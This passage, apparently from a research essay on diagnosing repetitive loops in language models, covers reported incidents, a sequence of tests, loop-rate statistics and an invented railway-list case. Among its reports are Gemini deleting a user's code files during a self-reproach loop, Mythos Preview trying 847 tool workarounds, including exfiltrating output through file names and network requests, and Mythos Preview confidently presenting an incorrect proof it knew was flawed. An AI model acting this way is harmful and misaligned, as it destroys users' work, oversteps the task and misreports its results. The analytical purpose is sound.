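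In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the user the correct output. Occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in Mythos Preview's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, so most of the feature's activity must have had causes other than thrashing.

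Anthropic did not see this distressed behaviour when people tried Opus 4.6 in ordinary use before its release. It expects thrashing to be rare outside training, where a model is less likely to meet the exact problems it has memorised. Changing the triangle's measurements would test whether memorisation explains the thrashing. If the model then settled on the correct new area, its difficulty would be specific to the memorised problem.

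### Gemini's self-reproach loops

In 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted conversations in which it insulted itself over and over. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates these reports to between June and early August. In one case, while trying to fix a bug in a user's code, Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then to the planet, the universe and all possible and impossible universes. It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times, according to PC Gamer. Gemini repeated one idea with new endings before it repeated the exact words, the same order that Duan and colleagues observed in reasoning models.

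The loops could do practical damage. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted all the code files it had created.

On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A Google DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Windows Central said that it affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that some updates had already gone out. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* notes that Google gave no further details. Business Insider asked the company for comment and got no reply.

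"Bug" could refer to a sampling setting, a fault in the software or something the model learned in training. Google could test these possibilities by rerunning the conversations with other settings or earlier checkpoints. The figure of less than 1% is an upper limit, which would allow for almost 100,000 affected conversations a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

Outsiders could still test whether Google's models are unusually prone to this kind of language. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks that included unsolvable number puzzles, and repeatedly rejected their answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, more than 70% of outputs from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the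 Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced escalating self-criticism but stayed coherent, whereas Gemma sometimes became completely incoherent.

Soligo and colleagues compared base and tuned models to find out where the behaviour came from, giving each model the beginning of a response to continue. When the beginning was neutral, 6% of the tuned Gemma model's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2% of its base model's. None of the continuations from the tuned versions of Qwen and OLMo did. Post-training therefore seems to have increased the tendency in Gemma and reduced it in the other two families. The researchers couldn't tell which part of Gemma's post-training was responsible because they had no records of it.

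The researchers then trained Gemma with DPO on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, each with one calm and one frustrated response. The average share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unlike the training examples, and scores on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning did not fall. Gemma had written the calm responses itself, after the researchers added reassuring sentences to the prompts, so it could already respond calmly before this training. When a puzzle is unsolvable, the desired response is to say calmly that it has no solution, so failing to solve it doesn't show a lack of ability.

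The training was better at preventing spirals than at ending them. When the researchers had the trained model continue from near the end of an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher. No model they tested recovered consistently from this point, which suggests a robustness failure once a spiral is under way.

For Gemma, this is good evidence against a capability limit. For Gemini, the evidence is only indirect, because Soligo and colleagues could not study its base models or retrain it. They also scored frustration, and a model can repeat itself without expressing any. Gemini may have learned its self-reproach in post-training, as Gemma apparently did, but the 86 identical sentences could have come from self-reinforcement or a decoding fault. Google has published too little to decide between these explanations.

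### A verbal habit traced to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The same image recurred in separate answers to different people, even when no single answer contained a loop. The habit is therefore closer to mode collapse, although it affected single words rather than whole answers.

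OpenAI first measured the habit after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. By these figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

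The prompt for this personality called for playful language, which could explain some of the difference without any fault in training. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

A small bonus can have a large effect if the KL penalty is weak, as with the café names. OpenAI does not say how large its bonus was or whether it used a KL penalty.

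OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet as training went on, mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company concludes that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can strengthen a habit. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

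This evidence is much better than what outsiders had for text-davinci-002, but it is still mostly correlational. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often, which shows the effect of removing the prompt but not the reward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would test the reward's effect directly.

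The evidence best supports an alignment failure. The models could write answers without goblins, and they mentioned goblins far less when nobody had asked for a playful style, so they could tell the two situations apart to some extent. The reward pushed them towards something OpenAI did not want. The case is less clear for users who chose the Nerdy personality, because some of them may have liked the goblins.

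### Agents that repeat failed actions

An agent can repeat actions as well as words. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes the model trying to answer a simple question with a tool that runs computer commands. The tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to use it. It tried increasingly unusual workarounds, such as writing the output into file names or sending it through network requests. It then apologized several times for being unable to answer.

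A detector that looks for identical commands could miss much of this repetition, because the model kept changing its method. Some persistence was reasonable, since a workaround might have succeeded. Without a working tool, the model may have had no way to answer the question, but it could have reported the broken tool much earlier. Its apology shows that it could write such a report, but it is unclear whether it could tell after twenty or a hundred attempts that the user would prefer one.

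In another case, the model was asked to prove an unprovable inequality. It quickly identified that the problem was underspecified but attempted a proof anyway. It wrote that it was giving up, but continued, then switched to a trivial version with the free variables set to zero. It worked through this version 56 times and confidently presented an incorrect final proof. The evidence for an alignment failure is stronger here because the model had already found the flaw and should have reported it.

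Anthropic also measured emotion vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as "desperate". In the proof, the "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled on the trivial version. Anthropic suggests that such representations may lead to some unwanted behaviour. The readings alone can't establish this, because repeated failure could cause both the reading and the behaviour.

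Other repetition comes from the software around an agent. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a change the company made on 26 March to save users money. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but because of a bug it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, the model repeated itself.

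Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April without changing the model, which makes this a serving fault. Finding the cause took more than a week even with full access to the code. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to detect. Two other changes, a lower default for the amount of reasoning and an instruction to write less, also reduced quality that spring, so users saw the effects of several faults at different times.

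An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had detected a problem by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to edit code with less research beforehand (InfoQ, 2026). From these files she could identify the change in behaviour, but not the line of code that caused it. The company's API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected, so outsiders could have run the same tasks there with the full reasoning history and learned that the weights were probably not at fault.

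More recent figures on emotional language do not show whether agents now loop less, because an agent can repeat a failed command hundreds of times without expressing distress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model expresses distress slightly less often in post-training than other recent models do. It also attributes almost all negative emotion in deployment to failed tasks.

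### What reports from use can show

Reports from training and everyday use can reveal failures that are too rare for a laboratory test to catch reliably. If a failure occurs in 0.01% of outputs, a test with 1,000 independent outputs has less than a 10% chance of containing any. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 outputs. Companies process far more than that, and they can search their records once they know what to look for.

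But the cases that become public are a biased sample. People shared Gemini's insults because they were funny or disturbing, and few would post a screenshot of an agent running the same command forty times. The number of public reports is therefore weak evidence of which model loops most. A developer's own rate is more useful if it includes a definition of the failure and the number of outputs searched. Google gave neither with its figure of "less than 1 percent".

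Outsiders can rarely reproduce reported repetition, because companies update their models and may have removed the fault by the time anyone investigates. OpenAI made one part of its account testable by publishing a command that runs Codex, its programming agent, without the instruction against mentioning goblins. Anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could compare outputs with and without that instruction to measure its effect, but this would not test OpenAI's finding about the role of the Nerdy reward.

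The company that explains a failure is usually also responsible for it, and may prefer to describe it as minor or already fixed. Even a candid account can be too narrow, as Anthropic's first explanation of thrashing was. Developers could make their conclusions easier to check by releasing prompts, settings and failure rates from before and after a fix. When they don't, outsiders can look for the same behaviour in an open model, as Soligo and colleagues did with Gemma.

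## Combining the tests on a single failure

No single test described so far can separate all four verdicts. A loop that persists after a change of settings may still be a capability limit, a robustness failure or an alignment failure, and an ablation that stops a loop may expose a gap in what the model knows. An investigator therefore has to run several tests on the same failure and find the verdict that best predicts all the results.

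### The order of the tests

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first. This saves money and can catch a wrong chat template or a missing stop token, either of which would spoil every later result.

1. Write down the wanted output, the detector and the threshold, then run the prompt again several times. The output that started the investigation doesn't count, because nobody would have investigated it if it hadn't failed.
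2. Correct the sampling settings, template, stop tokens and software, one at a time.
3. Reword the request without supplying any of the answer.
4. Draw many samples. The user's own settings show how often the model fails, but a higher temperature may be better for finding an ability. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues got the best results at temperature 0.2 with one attempt and at 0.8 with 100.
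5. Give the same prompts to the base model and to smaller and larger models from the same family.
6. Train a probe to read whether the model has the missing information and whether it can tell what the user wants.
7. Ablate the parts that seem to sustain the repetition, and the same number of random parts for comparison.
8. Fine-tune the model lightly on examples that don't contain the answer.

The table shows what each verdict predicts. The predictions are tendencies, and a result that fits one verdict rarely excludes the others.

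| Test | Access needed | Capability limit | Robustness failure | Alignment failure | Decoding or serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Any | Fails on most runs | Fails mainly on unusual inputs | Fails on ordinary inputs too | May depend on the server or settings |
| Correct settings and software | Partly open weights | Repetition continues | Repetition continues | Repetition continues | Repetition stops |
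| Reword | Any | No wording works | A more ordinary input works | A clearer request often works | Little reliable effect |
| Sample many times | Any | Almost no successes | Almost none on this input, many on others | Some successes | Successes depend on the settings |
| Compare models | Open weights, and training records to find the cause | Base and smaller models also fail | Related models may fail on the same input | Base model or an earlier checkpoint does better | Same weights work elsewhere |
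| Probe | Open weights | Needed information is missing | Information fades on this input | Information is present during the failure | Depends on the fault |
| Ablate | Open weights | Loop may stop, but the answer is still wrong | Answer may recover on this input | Loop may stop and a good answer appear | Fault remains |
| Fine-tune lightly | Open weights or a training service | No gain beyond the examples | Gain needs examples of the unusual input | Fast gain that carries over to other subjects | Fault remains |

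Tests that need no special access can show that the model has an ability, but they usually can't show which part of training caused the failure.

Before trusting a loop rate, an investigator should also check the detector by reading some of the outputs it flagged and some it didn't. Lazaridis and colleagues had people read 81 outputs without seeing the detectors' results, and the readers judged 44 of them repetitive. The researchers' own detector flagged 36 of those 44 and 5 others. Liquid AI's detector flagged only 26 of the 44 and one other. Most of the false alarms came from lines in which a model was checking its own list.

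### How precise a loop rate is

When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E2B for the 88 constellations without written reasoning, it looped in 7 of 8 runs. The observed rate is 88%, but eight runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives Wilson's formula for this. With an observed rate p̂ in n runs, the limits are

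(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 loops in 8 runs, this gives 53% to 98%, so the model may loop on this prompt about half the time or almost always. With 70 loops in 80 runs, the interval would be 78% to 93%.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 65% to 110% for the eight runs, though a proportion cannot exceed 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) warn against this formula in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* and recommend Wilson's for small samples.

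A different calculation is useful when every attempt to get the wanted output fails. Doctors have the same problem when a new treatment has caused no complications so far. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, look for the rate π at which n results in a row without the event would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

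For 50 failed attempts, this gives the 5.8% limit mentioned earlier. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which is to divide 3 by n. Here that gives 6%. This shortcut works when n is above 30.

The formula can also show how many attempts to plan:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − π)

It takes 14 failures in a row to show that the success rate is below 20%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. These limits apply only to the prompt, settings and model tested.

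If some attempts succeed, the investigator can estimate pass@k. For c successes in n samples, Chen and colleagues use

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With 3 successes in 50 samples, pass@10 is 49.6%. Simply putting the observed rate of 6% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 46.1%, and Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased.

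### Comparing the same prompts before and after a change

Suppose an investigator corrects a template and runs the same 40 prompts again. Seven loops disappear, one new loop appears and the other 32 results stay the same. If the correction made no difference, each of the eight changes would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1:

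p = 2 × (C(8, 0) + C(8, 1)) ÷ 2⁸ = 2 × 9 ÷ 256 = 0.070

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of the test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that probability is 8/256, so p falls to 0.039. The paper compares the tests in 9,595 scenarios with no real effect. At a 5% threshold, the exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 4%, so it is too cautious and will miss some real effects. The mid-p test's rate was closer to 5% without exceeding it.

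Sampling alone changes some results, so it is useful to run the unchanged model twice and count the differences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a test of this kind and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no real change. Without that limit, an investigator might take a high p-value from a small test as proof that a change had no effect.

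### Why prompts count as the independent units

E2B's seven loops were its only ones in 64 outputs without reasoning (eight runs on each of eight prompts), a loop rate of 10.9%. If all 64 outputs were independent, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in this rate, would be 3.9 percentage points. But all seven loops came from one prompt, which had a loop rate of 88%. A different set of eight prompts could easily have produced no loops, or three times as many.

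A simple solution is to calculate one loop rate per prompt and use those rates as the data. With m prompts whose rates have a standard deviation s,

standard error = s ÷ √m

In this case s is 30.9 points and m is 8, so the standard error is 10.9 points, almost three times as large. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one when researchers sample the same item repeatedly. It credits this to Miller, whose *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped data. Miller also advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy. In a study of loops, that would change the loop rate itself.

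Another method is the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the outputs for each one and recalculates the result. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lazaridis and colleagues' edit to Gemma 4 E4B reduced loops by 16.7 percentage points on new outputs. The interval was 8.3 to 25.0 points when they resampled individual outputs, but −2.1 to 49.0 when they resampled the six prompts first. The second interval includes zero, so the edit may have had no benefit.

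Rewordings of one question should also be treated as a single group, which is why *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions. Extra runs are still the right way to study a single prompt, but an investigator who wants to learn about long lists in general needs to test more lists.

### An invented case

This case and all its numbers are invented. A user asks an open chat model to list the 60 stations on a railway line in order. The model gets the first 38 right and then writes "Marsh Lane" for the remaining 22.

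The investigator writes down two wanted outputs. One is the complete list, and the other is an honest partial list that gives the stations the model can recall and states that the rest are missing. She also chooses 20 prompts about different railway lines, including the original prompt, before running any of them.

The output loops in 7 of 8 new runs of the original prompt. In one run of each of the 20 prompts, 16 outputs loop, three contain invented stations, and one includes a note that stations are missing, so none of the 20 lists is complete.

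She then runs the original weights in a different program, with the developer's template and recommended settings. Two loops disappear and one new loop appears, which leaves 15. If a fault had caused most of the loops, most of them should have disappeared.

She gives each of the four verdicts a starting probability of 25%. After each test, she multiplies each verdict's probability by the chance of that result under the verdict, then divides each product by the sum of all four. She judges that the loops had a 5% chance of surviving the software check under a decoding or serving fault, and a 90% chance under each of the other three verdicts. The products are 0.0125 for a fault and 0.225 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.6875, gives about 2% for a fault and 33% for each of the others.

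Next, she adds to every prompt a sentence asking the model to say how many stations are missing if it can't recall them all. The model gives an honest partial list in 17 of 20 outputs, compared with one before. The added sentence contains no station names, so the model could already write such a list.

However, the sentence also reveals what the user wants. To test whether the model can infer this from the original request, she shows it that request with a looped list and an honest partial list as possible answers. The model prefers the partial list for 19 of the 20 lines. When the request is for a handwriting sheet that repeats one station name, it prefers the repeated name in 18 of 20 cases.

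Fifty more samples from the original prompt contain no complete list, so the success rate on that prompt is probably below 5.8%. She then asks for single stations in separate conversations, such as "Which station comes after Holm Bridge?" The model gets 36 of the first 38 stations right, but only 3 of the 22 missing ones. The length of the list can't explain these errors.

She gives the base model the beginning of a printed list to continue. It can't name the missing stations either, but it ends 12 of the 20 lists early. The tuned model ends only one early, and the base model ends that list early too. In all 11 cases where the two models differ, the base model is the one that stops early, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.001. A smaller model with the same tuning goes wrong at station 21, and a larger one completes the list.

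The developer's published fine-tuning data contains 4,000 requests for lists. Every answer has the full number of entries, and none mentions anything missing. This could have taught the model to keep filling lists whether or not it knows the entries.

She trained a probe on lists of rivers and kings. In 17 of 20 outputs, it detects an unknown name just before the first wrong station. With random labels, it does no better than chance. The model therefore has some information about the gap in its knowledge when it begins to repeat itself, but the probe doesn't show that the model uses that information.

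When she switches off a group of attention heads, the number of looping outputs falls from 16 to 4, compared with 14 when she switches off random heads. None of the lists becomes complete, and most of the outputs that no longer loop contain made-up stations instead.

Finally, she fine-tunes the model on 50 partial lists about rivers and kings, each ending with a statement that entries are missing. The new version writes an honest partial list for 18 of the 20 railway lines but still completes none of the lists. A copy trained on 50 complete lists writes an honest partial list for only two lines. The new version still completes 19 of 20 short lists that the original model knew, so it hasn't simply learned to give up.

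She needs to update the probabilities separately for each wanted output. Each cell in the tables below gives the chance of the result under that verdict, then the rounded updated probability.

For the complete list:

| Result | Capability limit | Robustness failure | Alignment failure | Decoding or serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops survive the software check | 0.90 → 33% | 0.90 → 33% | 0.90 → 33% | 0.05 → 2% |
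| No complete list in 50 samples | 0.95 → 48% | 0.80 → 40% | 0.20 → 10% | 0.50 → 1% |
| Missing stations unknown when asked singly | 0.80 → 94% | 0.05 → 5% | 0.05 → 1% | 0.05 → under 1% |
| Base model lacks them, larger model has them | 0.80 → 97% | 0.40 → 3% | 0.30 → under 1% | 0.30 → under 1% |
| Ablation replaces loops with invented stations | 0.80 → 99% | 0.40 → 1% | 0.20 → under 1% | 0.30 → under 1% |

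For the honest partial list:

| Result | Capability limit | Robustness failure | Alignment failure | Decoding or serving fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops survive the software check | 0.90 → 33% | 0.90 → 33% | 0.90 → 33% | 0.05 → 2% |
| Added sentence produces partial lists | 0.05 → 4% | 0.30 → 25% | 0.80 → 68% | 0.50 → 2% |
| Model can tell which answer the user wants | 0.30 → 2% | 0.60 → 19% | 0.90 → 77% | 0.60 → 2% |
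| Base model stops more often, training lists never do | 0.30 → 1% | 0.30 → 8% | 0.80 → 90% | 0.30 → 1% |
| Training on other subjects produces partial lists | 0.10 → under 1% | 0.40 → 4% | 0.90 → 96% | 0.10 → under 1% |

The model starts to fail because it lacks the names of the remaining stations, which is a capability limit. It continues for 22 entries because tuning trained it to fill every list and never indicate that entries are missing, which is an alignment failure. Access to a timetable would supply the missing names, and partial lists in the training data would train the model to stop.

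The percentages are less certain than they look, because the chances in the tables are the investigator's judgements. If she had started with 10% for an alignment failure and 30% for each of the other verdicts, the probability of an alignment failure in the last table would have been 88% instead of 96%. The method also assumes that each result adds new evidence, so she left out the probe, which mostly repeats what the model's choice between two answers had already shown, and counted the 50 failed samples as one result.

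### When tests disagree

Suppose that, in the same invented case, another probe picks the right missing station from four options 85% of the time, but the model never names it in 50 attempts. Both results can be correct, because choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information, while naming one of 2,500 stations takes about 11. The activations may contain enough information to rule out three wrong answers but not enough to produce the right name.

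The investigator should rely on the 50 samples to judge whether users will get the name. The probe is better evidence of whether the model learned anything about the station, provided the probe also works on stations it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show that the model can produce the name.

Light fine-tuning on other railway lines could settle that question, as long as the examples don't contain any of the missing stations. If the model then named them, the ability was latent and the first table would need revising. If it still couldn't, the capability limit would remain the best explanation.

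Two tests gave conflicting results on Gemma 4 E4B. Switching off three neurons removed nearly all the loops, while light fine-tuning with Antidoom did not reduce them. The neuron edit is the better evidence on whether the model can avoid these loops, but neither result shows whether it knew the missing entries.

An investigator has to read the lists to find that out. After the edit, 87 of the 96 outputs ended on their own, compared with 85 before. The lists gained an average of 3.4 distinct entries with written reasoning and 1.6 without it. But on lists with a fixed set of right answers, the share of those answers that the model found hardly rose.
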